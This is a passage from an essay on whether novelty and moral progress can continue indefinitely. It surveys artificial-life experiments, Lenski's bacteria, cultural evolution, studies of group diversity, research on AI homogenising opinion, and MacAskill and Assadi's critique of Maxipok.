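Even the successful organisms repeat eventually, unless chance keeps intervening. "Unbounded" here means going more than 128 steps without repeating. A seven-cell organism, its 256 possible rules and a seven-cell environment have 2⁷ × 2⁸ × 2⁷ joint states, or about 4.2 million, so the organism must start repeating within that many steps.

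### Whether life could go on forever

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could last forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not its material, which would let our descendants take forms suited to extreme cold, such as a computer or a cloud of dust grains. A colder mind would think more slowly but use less energy per thought.

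Slowing down isn't enough, because a society also has to radiate its waste heat into space, and below a certain temperature it can't do so fast enough. Dyson's solution is for the society to hibernate, staying awake for a shrinking fraction of the time and radiating heat while it sleeps. In his example, its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The amount of thinking done per year then falls as t^(−3/4), so the total grows without limit, as t^(1/4). But energy use per year falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough to keep the total finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about as much energy to last forever as the sun gives off in eight hours.

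Dyson also wanted the society to keep learning, because he thought immortality would hardly be worthwhile for people who had to erase their past to make room for new experiences. A digital memory can't grow forever if the number of atoms is fixed. He suggested storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, which people could measure more and more precisely as the universe expanded. This memory's capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time, much more slowly than the total amount of thinking. So the society could always add something new to its archives, but the share of its experience it could keep would shrink towards zero.

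Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), replied that life in our universe cannot be eternal. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson answered that his argument still works for life that resembles an analog computer more than a digital one. But the argument fails if the accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers have observed since the late 1990s, continues.

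Noyes and Lindesay explain why in *Scientific Eschatology*. If dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant, every galaxy outside our local supercluster will disappear from view within about 65 billion years. The region our descendants could still observe would have finite entropy, so it could hold only a finite amount of information. Memory could not grow forever, and the region would eventually return to earlier states, like the row of light bulbs.

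They see possible ways out. Dark energy may not stay constant. The edge of the observable region is also very slightly warm, and a clever enough society might run on that heat indefinitely. But the heat would supply energy without enlarging the memory, so life might go on forever without endless novelty.

If Krauss and Starkman are right, novelty ends in every possible future, and Vidal's ultimate good, an evolutionary process that never ends, is out of reach within this universe. In that case, the end of novelty can't by itself make the fixed world a catastrophe. Only a *premature* end could, just as only premature extinction counts as a catastrophe. Dyson estimates that the smallest stars will shine for about 10¹⁴ years. If people could otherwise have kept inventing for that long, a civilisation that stopped after a million years would have used one hundred-millionth of the time available.

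### Digital worlds that stalled

In practice, novelty has usually ended long before any physical limit. In Tierra, the virtual world of self-copying programs, it dwindled after a lively start. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* describes an attempt to measure the complexity of Tierra's programs, defined roughly as the number of instructions in a program that, if changed, would alter how it interacts with others. The first program had 80 instructions and a complexity of about 70. Its descendants reached more than 500 instructions without becoming more complex. One that appeared about halfway through the run had 397 instructions but a complexity of only about 34.

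Avida, a similar system, also produced a rich variety of programs, but then fewer and fewer new kinds appeared. Researchers did get its programs to grow more complex by setting them a series of arithmetic problems and giving extra processor time to those that solved them. But people had chosen the problems, and the programs would presumably have stopped growing more complex once they had solved them all.

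One explanation is that the programs quickly exhaust the possibilities of their simple surroundings. This fits Adams and colleagues' finding that larger environments help. It is also mildly reassuring about the fixed world, because scientists there would still have all of nature to investigate.

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics to compare digital worlds with real life. These measure how long each component of a system, such as a gene or a family of animals, persists. Researchers then compare the results with those from a "neutral" version of the system, in which survival is a matter of luck. If components keep arising that last longer than luck would explain, evolution is still producing useful novelties. Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder found that this activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the digital systems they tested.

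*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses of this method. Researchers have to choose the components in advance, and the statistics don't show when a component takes on a new function. Feathers, for instance, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly.

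The success of life on Earth may also be misleading because of the bias Bostrom gave as a reason to distrust past progress. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* notes that digital worlds are free of this bias. They may therefore be better evidence of how evolution usually goes, though they are far smaller and simpler than a planet.

A later digital world, Alastair Channon's Geb, did pass a version of the activity test. But Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of its most complex individuals grows only with the logarithm of the world's size and of the limit on neurons per individual. Each equal gain in complexity therefore requires multiplying the size of the system. If inventions in general became this much harder to find, even a society that never chose to stop changing would eventually change very slowly.

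Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley tried to work out what an open-ended system needs. They proposed four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must pass some demanding test before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways to pass it.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. There must be no built-in limit on how complex they can become.

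Chromaria is an artificial world built to test four conditions proposed as necessary for endless novelty. Its colourful creatures have to find a place that matches their own colours, where they settle and become part of the landscape for later creatures. Evolution stagnated when a condition was missing. This suggests that the missing condition is necessary in Chromaria, but not that a system that meets all four will keep producing novelty.

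### Improvement without new forms

Evolution can keep improving organisms without producing much that is new. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* grown from the same ancestor. Every day since, apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little sugar. The bacteria go through six or seven generations a day.

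After 50,000 generations, the E. coli in Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment were still getting fitter, as measured by how fast they grew in competition with their thawed ancestors. Lenski's group compared two curves for fitness over time t. The first, 1 + at/(b + t), levels off at 1 + a, while the second, (1 + bt)^a, rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. The second curve fitted the data better, and it also predicted the later data more accurately when both were fitted only to the early data. So improvement may have no end even in an environment that hardly ever changes.

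But most of this improvement was better growth on the same sugar. The most striking novelty appeared in only one of the twelve populations, after about 31,000 generations, when some bacteria began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid all along. If a fixed world resembled the other eleven, its people might keep getting better at what they already did without ever taking up anything new.

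In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) examined the same issue in DISHTINY, a simulation in which digital cells gather resources, reproduce and join into bodies. They evolved 40 populations over 101 three-hour sessions, then studied one population closely because its bodies had an unusual lopsided shape.

Ten distinct body forms appeared. To measure adaptation, Moreno and colleagues took the most common genome from each session and matched it 20 times against the population from the session before. The later genome was clearly fitter in 57 of 100 cases and clearly less fit in 20, with no clear difference in the other 23. They measured complexity by counting the instructions a genome could not lose without becoming less fit.

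New forms, fitness and complexity did not move together. One new body form arrived as complexity jumped from 25 to 43. Another arrived as complexity fell from more than 30 to fewer than 10, yet a later specimen of that form was fitter than its predecessors. During one stretch of about twenty sessions, complexity rose from 27 to 46 while the body form stayed the same. In four sessions, the population had become less fit when tested alone but fitter when tested with its rival strain present, so whether a change was an improvement depended on the presence of the rival.

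Because Moreno and colleagues chose this population for its striking bodies, it can show that the three measures sometimes diverge, but not how often. It also leaves open whether evolution was slowing down. Later sessions brought fewer clear changes in fitness, but the simulation itself had slowed by about three quarters, so there was also less time for such changes to occur.

These results suggest that progress of one kind is not a reliable sign of continuing novelty in general. For example, an economy could become more efficient and its legal code more intricate every year while people lived exactly as their grandparents had.

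### Evolution driven by language models

In older digital worlds, programs changed by random mutation. In some newer systems, language models generate the changes instead. A model trained on human writing can draw on a vast range of ideas, which might keep these systems from running out of novelty as early as Tierra did.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, applied this to Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a virtual computer. In each round, a language model evolves a new program to beat all the earlier ones. The programs became harder to defeat, even for opponents they had not faced. But separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Core War may have only a few very good strategies, in which case better inventors would find them sooner.

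*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to generate novelty. A language model names a target, such as an extraterrestrial life form, and an optimiser adjusts a simulation until its images match the description. The model then proposes another target, and the process repeats. This produced more novelty from one round to the next, partly because the model was given only the latest target and could propose anything to follow it. The drawback is that later stages need not build on earlier ones.

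*TerraLingua* (2026) tackles that problem by letting agents write texts that outlast them. The agents are run by language models and live on a grid where food is limited and lives are short. They can talk, reproduce, and read and revise the texts earlier agents left. The models don't learn during a run, so any lasting growth in knowledge has to take place in the texts.

In these runs the agents developed cooperative norms, divided up work and tried to set up governments. Their texts branched into lineages, as manuscripts and technologies do. This is better evidence of cumulative change than a stream of unrelated images would be. But Tierra also looked inventive at first, so the more important test is whether such worlds still produce new institutions after a thousand generations.

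Agents trained on millions of books about laws and governments may be repeating human history rather than producing anything new. Researchers could check this by training a model only on texts written before some institution existed and seeing whether its agents invented that institution.

The recent systems have made it easier to start producing novelty, but none of these experiments shows that it can continue indefinitely. Where the rules reward only one kind of success, as in Core War, even very capable inventors can arrive at very similar solutions.

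### What counts as new

Whether a system has stalled depends on the definition of open-endedness, and researchers still disagree about it. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds only a handful of recent papers that try to formalize the idea. Soros and colleagues list several older definitions. One requires far more possible types than there are individuals in any realistic population. Another requires that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. A program that prints random strings of a hundred letters meets the first definition, since there are more such strings than it could ever print, but fails the second because the fixed length limits how complex the strings can become.

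López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure called Ω and apply it to networks of 100 switches, each of which turns on or off depending on a few of the others. Ω is high if a network keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles of behaviour. It is zero if the network settles into one cycle forever or never returns to an earlier state. This almost reverses the approach of Adams and colleagues, for whom a system that ran for a very long time without repeating a state would be a prime example of unbounded evolution.

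The two studies do agree that random changes to the rules did badly. Both also suggest that what keeps novelty going depends heavily on the details. In the networks, occasionally changing from one set of rules to another gave the highest Ω when there were few connections and all the switches changed in step. It gave almost none when the connections were more uneven and the switches changed at random times. That should make us cautious about any general method for keeping a society inventive.

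Tim Taylor, in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of novelty, and this distinction is more useful for thinking about the fixed world. Exploratory novelty is a new arrangement within a known range of possibilities, such as an animal with one more vertebra than its relatives. Expansive novelty adds to that range but can still be described with familiar concepts, as when a new species joins an existing genus. Transformational novelty, such as the first eyes or the first winged flight, needs a new concept to describe it.

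In music, roughly speaking, a new tune in a familiar style is exploratory, a new style is expansive, and the invention of recorded sound, which let people hear performers who had died, was transformational.

Unlike some of his colleagues, Taylor counts endless exploration as a kind of open-endedness, because a fixed range of possibilities can be too large for evolution to work through in the lifetime of the universe. On this view, a fixed world whose composers kept writing in the old styles could be open-ended in one respect for as long as it lasted. Someone who finds that inadequate probably cares about transformational novelty, the kind that researchers understand least. Taylor finds that the standard account of evolution, based on growth, selection and reproduction, explains only how exploration continues.

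Fixed institutions might restrict transformational novelty without anyone intending it. Printing, for example, eventually led to copyright, newspapers and new kinds of school. A society that could not create new institutions might invent the press but miss most of what followed from it.

### How human culture became open-ended

Culture is a second real example of open-ended change, and researchers can study how it began. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, argue that our ancestors' culture was once bounded, like that of other apes today, and became unbounded as humans evolved.

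Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites and stones to crack nuts, and groups differ in which tools they use. But on the theory that Borg and colleagues favour, a chimpanzee mostly doesn't copy these techniques. Seeing others at work draws its attention to the stick and the termites, and it then works out the technique for itself, as any healthy chimpanzee could. Because each animal starts afresh, the group's techniques can't go far beyond what one individual could discover. Some evidence suggests that apes can build on earlier techniques a little, but only in special conditions.

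Humans can copy know-how they could not have invented. Borg and colleagues imagine people who catch fish by hitting them with a rock. Someone ties a fibre to the rock to pull it back after a throw. Others later use several rocks and fibres, then join the fibres into a net. Another group starts with a stick and ends up with a spear-thrower. Each step depends on the ones before it, and people can also combine steps from separate traditions.

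This process requires people to pass on techniques, keep changes to them and continue making new changes. If people lack any of these abilities, culture becomes bounded again. The description of the fixed world doesn't include any loss of these abilities in art or science. In morals and politics, its people pass things on perfectly but no longer make changes.

If open-endedness had to evolve, it may be hard to recover once lost. Borg and colleagues think the transition to it took at least a few hundred thousand years, and perhaps a few million, and they know of no other species that has completed it. Lenski's experiments with bacteria also suggest that recovery could be hard. His group kept frozen samples and replayed evolution from different dates. Trillions of cells from the first 15,000 generations failed to evolve the ability to eat citrate, but some descendants of later samples evolved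 it again, apparently because an earlier mutation had made it easier. A system that loses such a stepping stone may take a very long time to regain it, even if nothing prevents it from doing so.

But unlike apes, the people of the fixed world would still have language, schools and libraries, and a few inquisitive children might be enough to restart moral and political change. That would be much harder if the founders of the fixed world had altered human nature to remove the wish for such change, or destroyed the record of other ways of life. So how reversible the fixed world is depends less on how long it has lasted than on whether its founders did either of these things.

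### Novelty that nobody wants

Whether novelty is good depends on what is new. A computer that printed a thousand random digits every second would almost certainly never print the same thousand twice before the sun burned out, but its output would be worthless.

Researchers have had to adjust their measures so that random noise doesn't score highly. By the usual mathematical definition, a random string is as complex as a string can be, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* therefore uses a definition that depends on who interprets the string. To a human reader, nearly all random strings mean the same thing, namely gibberish, so their complexity is zero. Ω also gives noise a score of zero.

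These choices are sensible, but the researchers made them because they already believed noise was uninteresting, so a high score isn't independent evidence that novelty is valuable. A low score also doesn't show that a quiet society is badly off, since a network that settles into one cycle gets the same zero as static, whether the cycle is pleasant or miserable.

Novelty that isn't noise can still be harmful. Some of the most ingenious programs that evolved in Tierra were parasites. One kind took over other programs' processor time and used it to copy itself, which it could do only by cooperating in groups. These parasites were new and well adapted, but biologists can admire them without wanting anything similar in human society.

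## Whether diverse societies reach better values and knowledge

Mill's case for experiments of living assumes that a society with many ways of life will notice more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested versions of this claim with laboratory experiments and computer models, mostly on problems that have a right answer.

### An experiment with virtual medicine

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student started with six ingredients and had 72 attempts, mixing three ingredients each time and seeing how well the mixture worked.

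Two of the 56 possible mixtures unlocked a new ingredient. One opened a path through ingredients A1, A2 and A3, and the other opened a path through B1, B2 and B3. Going further required both A3 and B3, so a group that explored only one path would eventually get stuck.

The students worked in groups of six. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs. These students saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts, and then individual members visited other pairs for three attempts at a time.

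| Ingredients found | Fully connected groups (12) | Partly connected groups (12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If connections made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would be in the same condition is about 1 in 200.

Derex and Boyd think copying explains the result. In almost 70% of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. The fully connected groups therefore did better at first, but their members soon followed the same path, and leaving it would have meant lower scores for a while. On average, they made their best remedy after only 35 attempts.

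Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path.

The result also depends on the kind of problem. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which better-connected groups did better. Participants searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere at any time, so early choices didn't limit later ones. Social change can resemble either task. A town can repeal a curfew quickly, but a country that has built its schools, taxes and pensions around one kind of household can't easily try another.

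Isolation has drawbacks that the experiment left out. The students could copy a recipe perfectly, whereas a small, isolated community may lose a skill when its few experts die. In a later model, described in *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) found that an intermediate level of fragmentation works best. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, may be a real example. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, they use 32 medicinal plants, but researchers found nobody who knew every one. The knowledge is spread across camps whose members meet from time to time.

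There is some evidence from modern science too. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that published claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to hold up in repeat experiments if they came from centralised research communities, apparently because the original experiments had not been independent. This is a correlation, and centralised communities may differ from others in ways besides their connections.

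### Random teams against the best individuals

Diversity might also help because people with different methods get stuck in different places. Hong and Page (2004) tested this idea with a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, where teams of randomly chosen solvers beat teams of the best individual solvers. The finding became influential well beyond economics. For example, a brief to the US Supreme Court cited it to support diversity in the armed forces.

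The simulated problem is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height. Higher points are better answers. Each solver has a list of three different step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. This solver checks the point 3 ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 7 and 12, and repeats the list until no step helps. In a team, each member starts where the previous one got stuck.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation. Teams of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53, while random teams reached 94.82 and did better on 97.6% of 1,000 loops. The best solvers on any given loop had very similar lists. On one loop, all nine lists included the steps 4 and 12, so when one solver got stuck, the others could rarely help.

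Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues is trivial in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem's assumptions already imply that all the solvers together always find the best answer and that the best solver alone sometimes does not. It then compares a team large enough to contain every kind of solver with a team of identical copies of the best one.

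Thompson illustrates this with a die whose six faces each represent a solver. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once. If we roll 10,000 times and keep the fifty best results, we get fifty copies of one solver, who do no better than a single copy. Because employers can't hire copies of the same applicant, the theorem is no guide to hiring.

Thompson also thinks that randomness, not diversity, explains the simulation. In her tests, teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random team. But that score compares lists position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different. Grim and colleagues built teams whose lists covered as many step sizes as possible, and these teams clearly beat random ones. She seems right about the theorem, but a wide range of methods does explain the simulation.

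Grim and colleagues have a different objection to using the simulation as an argument against experts. Because the heights are random, a solver that does well on one loop has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When neighbouring points had similar heights, success on one loop predicted success on others, as real expertise would. Teams of the best solvers then did slightly better than random teams, but random teams did better again when solvers could draw on a much wider range of step sizes. Diverse teams can therefore outperform teams of the best solvers, but *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that models of this kind provide no reliable evidence of when they do.

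### When scientists share too much

Even equally able people using the same method can go wrong by sharing their results too quickly. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) showed this with a model of scientists who learn from their own and their colleagues' experiments.

Suppose doctors know that an old treatment cures 50% of patients but don't know that a new one cures 51%. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on 100 patients, and they will abandon it if fewer than half recover. There is about a 25% chance that fewer than half of the 1,000 patients recover. If the doctors pool their results, all ten then give up, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

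If each doctor looks only at her own patients, she has about a 38% chance of giving up. But the chance that all ten give up is only about 1 in 15,000. Those who continue can persuade the others if they eventually communicate.

Zollman found that communities that shared less were more reliable in some circumstances but slower to reach an answer. Sharing less helps most when the alternatives are hard to tell apart. If the new treatment cured 70% of patients, the doctors would almost certainly notice no matter how they shared their results.

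The diversity in this argument is temporary. In a 2010 paper that Concept Cartography quotes, Zollman says diversity should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they never settle on one. He found that withholding information and giving people extreme initial opinions each preserve diversity, but doing both makes it last too long. Someone who wants diversity for Zollman's reasons should therefore be content for everyone to agree once they have explored enough.

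### Whether AI makes people more alike

If a billion people consult a few similar AI systems, they might come to resemble one of Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes how this could happen. People tell a chatbot what they think, and developers train later versions on what people say. The chatbot then repeats those opinions to users who take it for an independent source, so everyone unknowingly counts the same evidence twice. In the paper's model, a group of 100 users and one AI system settles on a false belief even when the users and the system each give the other's opinions just over a tenth of the weight they give their own.

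The paper also reports a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with differing opinions on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, read everyone's opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion.

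This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would affect real people. The agents all ran on the same model, were told to trust the authority, and received no new evidence from the world.

The real-world data are less clear. They come from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. During that time, the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages became less varied among users of GPT-4 but more varied among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety moved downwards after new versions arrived, but only two changes were statistically significant.

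*The Lock-in Hypothesis* treats these findings as early evidence and leaves the cause of the drops uncertain. The data also concern the topics people discussed, which can narrow without their beliefs becoming more alike, since two people who talk only about abortion may still disagree about it.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were. Randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river.

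Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will score as similar even if they contain different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggests.

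They also tested newer models on twelve topics and found that metaphors about time were among the least varied. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them, but the models also made dozens of rarer comparisons, and rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. Neither group of researchers collected metaphors from people for comparison, and many people would presumably also write that time is a river.

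A society's diversity depends on what people produce with AI's help. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which writers who took ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but that were also more alike. If every writer took ideas from a model to get higher ratings, each story might improve while the whole collection became duller.

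But *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, mostly found no such narrowing. After language models arrived, one measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. Papers did, however, share about a tenth more four-word phrases than in the preceding decade. Vocabulary is also a poor guide to ideas, since researchers might describe very similar projects in more varied words.

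### What carries over to moral questions

Nearly all this research uses an agreed measure of success. The students in Montpellier saw a score after every attempt, and the simulated solvers all searched for the highest point. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) points out that the theorem assumes everyone ranks the possible answers in the same way and that exactly one answer is best. People who disagree about morals often rank the answers differently.

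Some moral disputes depend partly on facts we can check. If one country stops imprisoning drug users and its neighbour doesn't, both can learn what happens to addiction and crime. The experiments are most relevant to disputes like this. They are less relevant to whether animals have rights, because a society that mistreats animals may never receive feedback comparable to a low score in an experiment.

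People may also copy the wrong societies. The students copied whoever had the best remedy, which was usually sensible, but nations tend to copy the rich and powerful, whose morals need not be better. Contact between societies could then spread the values of those that win wars.

*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio 2025) models scientists who judge the same approaches by different standards, which is closer to the moral case. An approach is a list of choices, each with two options, and scientists may disagree about how good each choice is. The community does best when its members constantly share everything they have tried, including what they consider failures, because an approach that is useless to one scientist may be useful to another. Under certain conditions, moderately diverse communities end up more satisfied than uniform ones.

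Zollman's model supports limiting communication, because too much of it can lead people with the same standards to the same mistake. Michelini and Osorio's model instead supports sharing freely when standards differ, since people are then less likely to follow one another blindly. But Michelini and Osorio measure success by how satisfied each scientist is by her own standards. A society of contented slaveholders would count as a success by that measure, so the model can't show whether diversity corrects bad standards.

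We should therefore distinguish diversity of ideas from separation between communities. Isolated communities can all make the same choice, as three of the groups in Montpellier did, while a single country can contain many opinions if it protects dissenters. Separation can produce diversity, but people also need enough contact to learn from each other's ideas and enough freedom to act on what they learn. If the fixed world consisted of a thousand towns with different creeds, their diversity would not lead to better values or knowledge, because no town would ever revise its creed.

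Diversity can also protect bad practices. Switzerland's cantons could decide for themselves whether women voted in cantonal elections. This freedom let Vaud extend the vote to women in 1959 and set an example for the other cantons, but it also let the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden keep refusing until 1990, when the country's highest court overruled them.

Delay matters because people suffer until a society corrects its wrongs. Suppose a unified society has a 60% chance of correcting a serious wrong after 10 years, and otherwise never does. A more divided society has a 90% chance of correcting it, but takes 100 years. Over a period of T years, the wrong continues for an average of 6 + 0.4T years in the unified society and 90 + 0.1T years in the divided one, so the divided society does better only if T is more than 280 years. If these numbers are anywhere near right, someone concerned with the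 next million years has much more reason to favour diversity than someone concerned with people alive today.

### Evidence about moral change

Historians could compare how soon different societies gave up practices that almost everyone now condemns, such as slavery and judicial torture, and see whether the more diverse or less connected ones did so earlier. They would also have to count the good practices each society gave up. If diverse societies simply change more often, they will abandon religious toleration as readily as torture, and abandoning more of both would not be evidence of better judgement.

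Such a comparison still judges the past by present standards. A partial remedy is to look at the choices of people who have lived under both arrangements, such as migrants and people who lived through a reform, because they know more than those who have lived under only one. Their preferences would be fairly good evidence about divorce law, but very poor evidence about the treatment of animals, who can't report which system they prefer.

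Language models might allow a more direct test. ProgressGym, a 2024 project, trained models on texts from each of nine centuries. Its tasks for AI systems were to track changes in human values, predict the next changes and account for AI's own influence on them. Researchers could use models trained only on eighteenth-century texts to simulate many communities, connect some more closely than others, and see which turn against slavery. But the texts come mostly from literate people, so the models would reflect little of what enslaved people thought. Any result would also need support from experiments with living people.

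One such experiment could test the effect of AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, so that researchers can randomly assign users to different versions. They could give everyone in one group the same assistant, give the other group a range of assistants with different outlooks, and compare the groups' moral beliefs after a year. To measure learning as well as variety, they could then show both groups new factual evidence that bears on one of those beliefs, such as strong evidence that fish feel pain, and see which group is more willing to reconsider.

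## Whether preserving diversity should rank with preventing extinction

Even if diverse societies learn more, governments may have to choose between preserving diversity and increasing safety. Bostrom proposed a rule for such choices, Maxipok, under which people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

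Bostrom's argument rests on how many people could live in the future. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake on Earth alone, lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. He calls Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too. He also distinguishes it from choosing the action with the best worst case, which would mean always planning for extinction because nobody can rule it out completely.

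### A world government that prevents extinction

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi and published in January 2026, tests the rule with an example. In the example, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would remove this risk. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the world 5% less valuable at every later time.

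MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K₀ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if people take the action. If the future is worth nothing after a catastrophe, the action changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how valuable the future would be given survival.

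Suppose surviving without the world government is worth 100. The government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming it therefore lowers expected value from 99 to 95. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the existential impact and forms the government anyway.

If the risk were r instead of 1%, the future without the government would be worth 100 × (1 − r). This falls below 95 only when r is more than 5%, so the government is worthwhile only if it removes more than 5 percentage points of risk.

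By Greaves's test, a loss of 5% is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. Yet in this example, preventing that loss matters more than reducing the risk of extinction. So preserving diversity can take priority over preventing extinction, even though losing diversity is much less bad than extinction.

How often this happens depends on how much of the future's value comes from diversity. Someone who simply adds up wellbeing might say none. With the discount for repeated lives used earlier, and K set at 100, a uniform world that never changed was worth 99% less than the most varied one. Anyone who accepts that figure should think preventing such a world is almost as important as preventing extinction. Others may doubt that we can weigh diversity against survival at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats survival, the capacities of civilisation and human agency as separate aspects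 of the future, which need not share a scale.

The example also combines two harms, authoritarian control and reduced diversity. If authoritarian control accounts for 4 of the 5 points, a liberal world government whose only harm was reduced diversity would break even, losing 1 point and gaining 1.

The loss of diversity must also be permanent. Suppose the government collapses after 1,000 years, diversity recovers, and civilisation lasts a million years. The future is then only 0.005% less valuable, so removing the 1% risk of extinction is worth about 200 times as much as preventing the loss. Most of the case for ranking diversity alongside survival therefore depends on whether anyone could make the loss permanent.

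Finally, the calculation leaves out what people owe to one another now. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Many people would accept less diversity to avoid that risk, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

### Whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless

Maxipok would work well if the second term of the formula hardly ever mattered. This requires what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the assumption that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can lead to a future in between. If Dichotomy is true, a world worth 95% or 50% of the best is not a realistic outcome. They examine three defences of this assumption.

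One argument comes from Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best course over time. A future that started at 1% of the possible value might then end up at 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

They also consider the argument that the enormously rich people of the future might spend nearly everything on moral aims, even if they cared about them only a little, because people's desire for personal comforts soon runs out. But some selfish desires don't run out. If a million people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral aims can also be mistaken. For example, people might cover the galaxy with temples to their favourite god.

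A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok* offers a better argument for convergence. People who want to do whatever is right, but aren't sure what that is, could pool their evidence and reach similar conclusions. The reader concedes that this doesn't work if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. And if everyone under the world government already thinks alike, they have less to pool, so the loss of diversity could prevent the convergence that was supposed to make the loss harmless.

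Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and that most civilisations that survive will come near it. This defence works only if the limit lies in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, many surviving civilisations will fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the world may already be close to it, so humanity's survival would add little.

MacAskill and Assadi also point out that a limit may make no practical difference in a universe with many other civilisations. Suppose a total wellbeing of x has a value of x/(1 + x). If humanity is alone, a future with a wellbeing of 2 is only a third better than one with a wellbeing of 1. But if aliens have produced a wellbeing of 1,000, the larger human future adds almost exactly twice as much value as the smaller one. Someone who believed in the limit would then have nearly as much reason to improve the future as someone who didn't.

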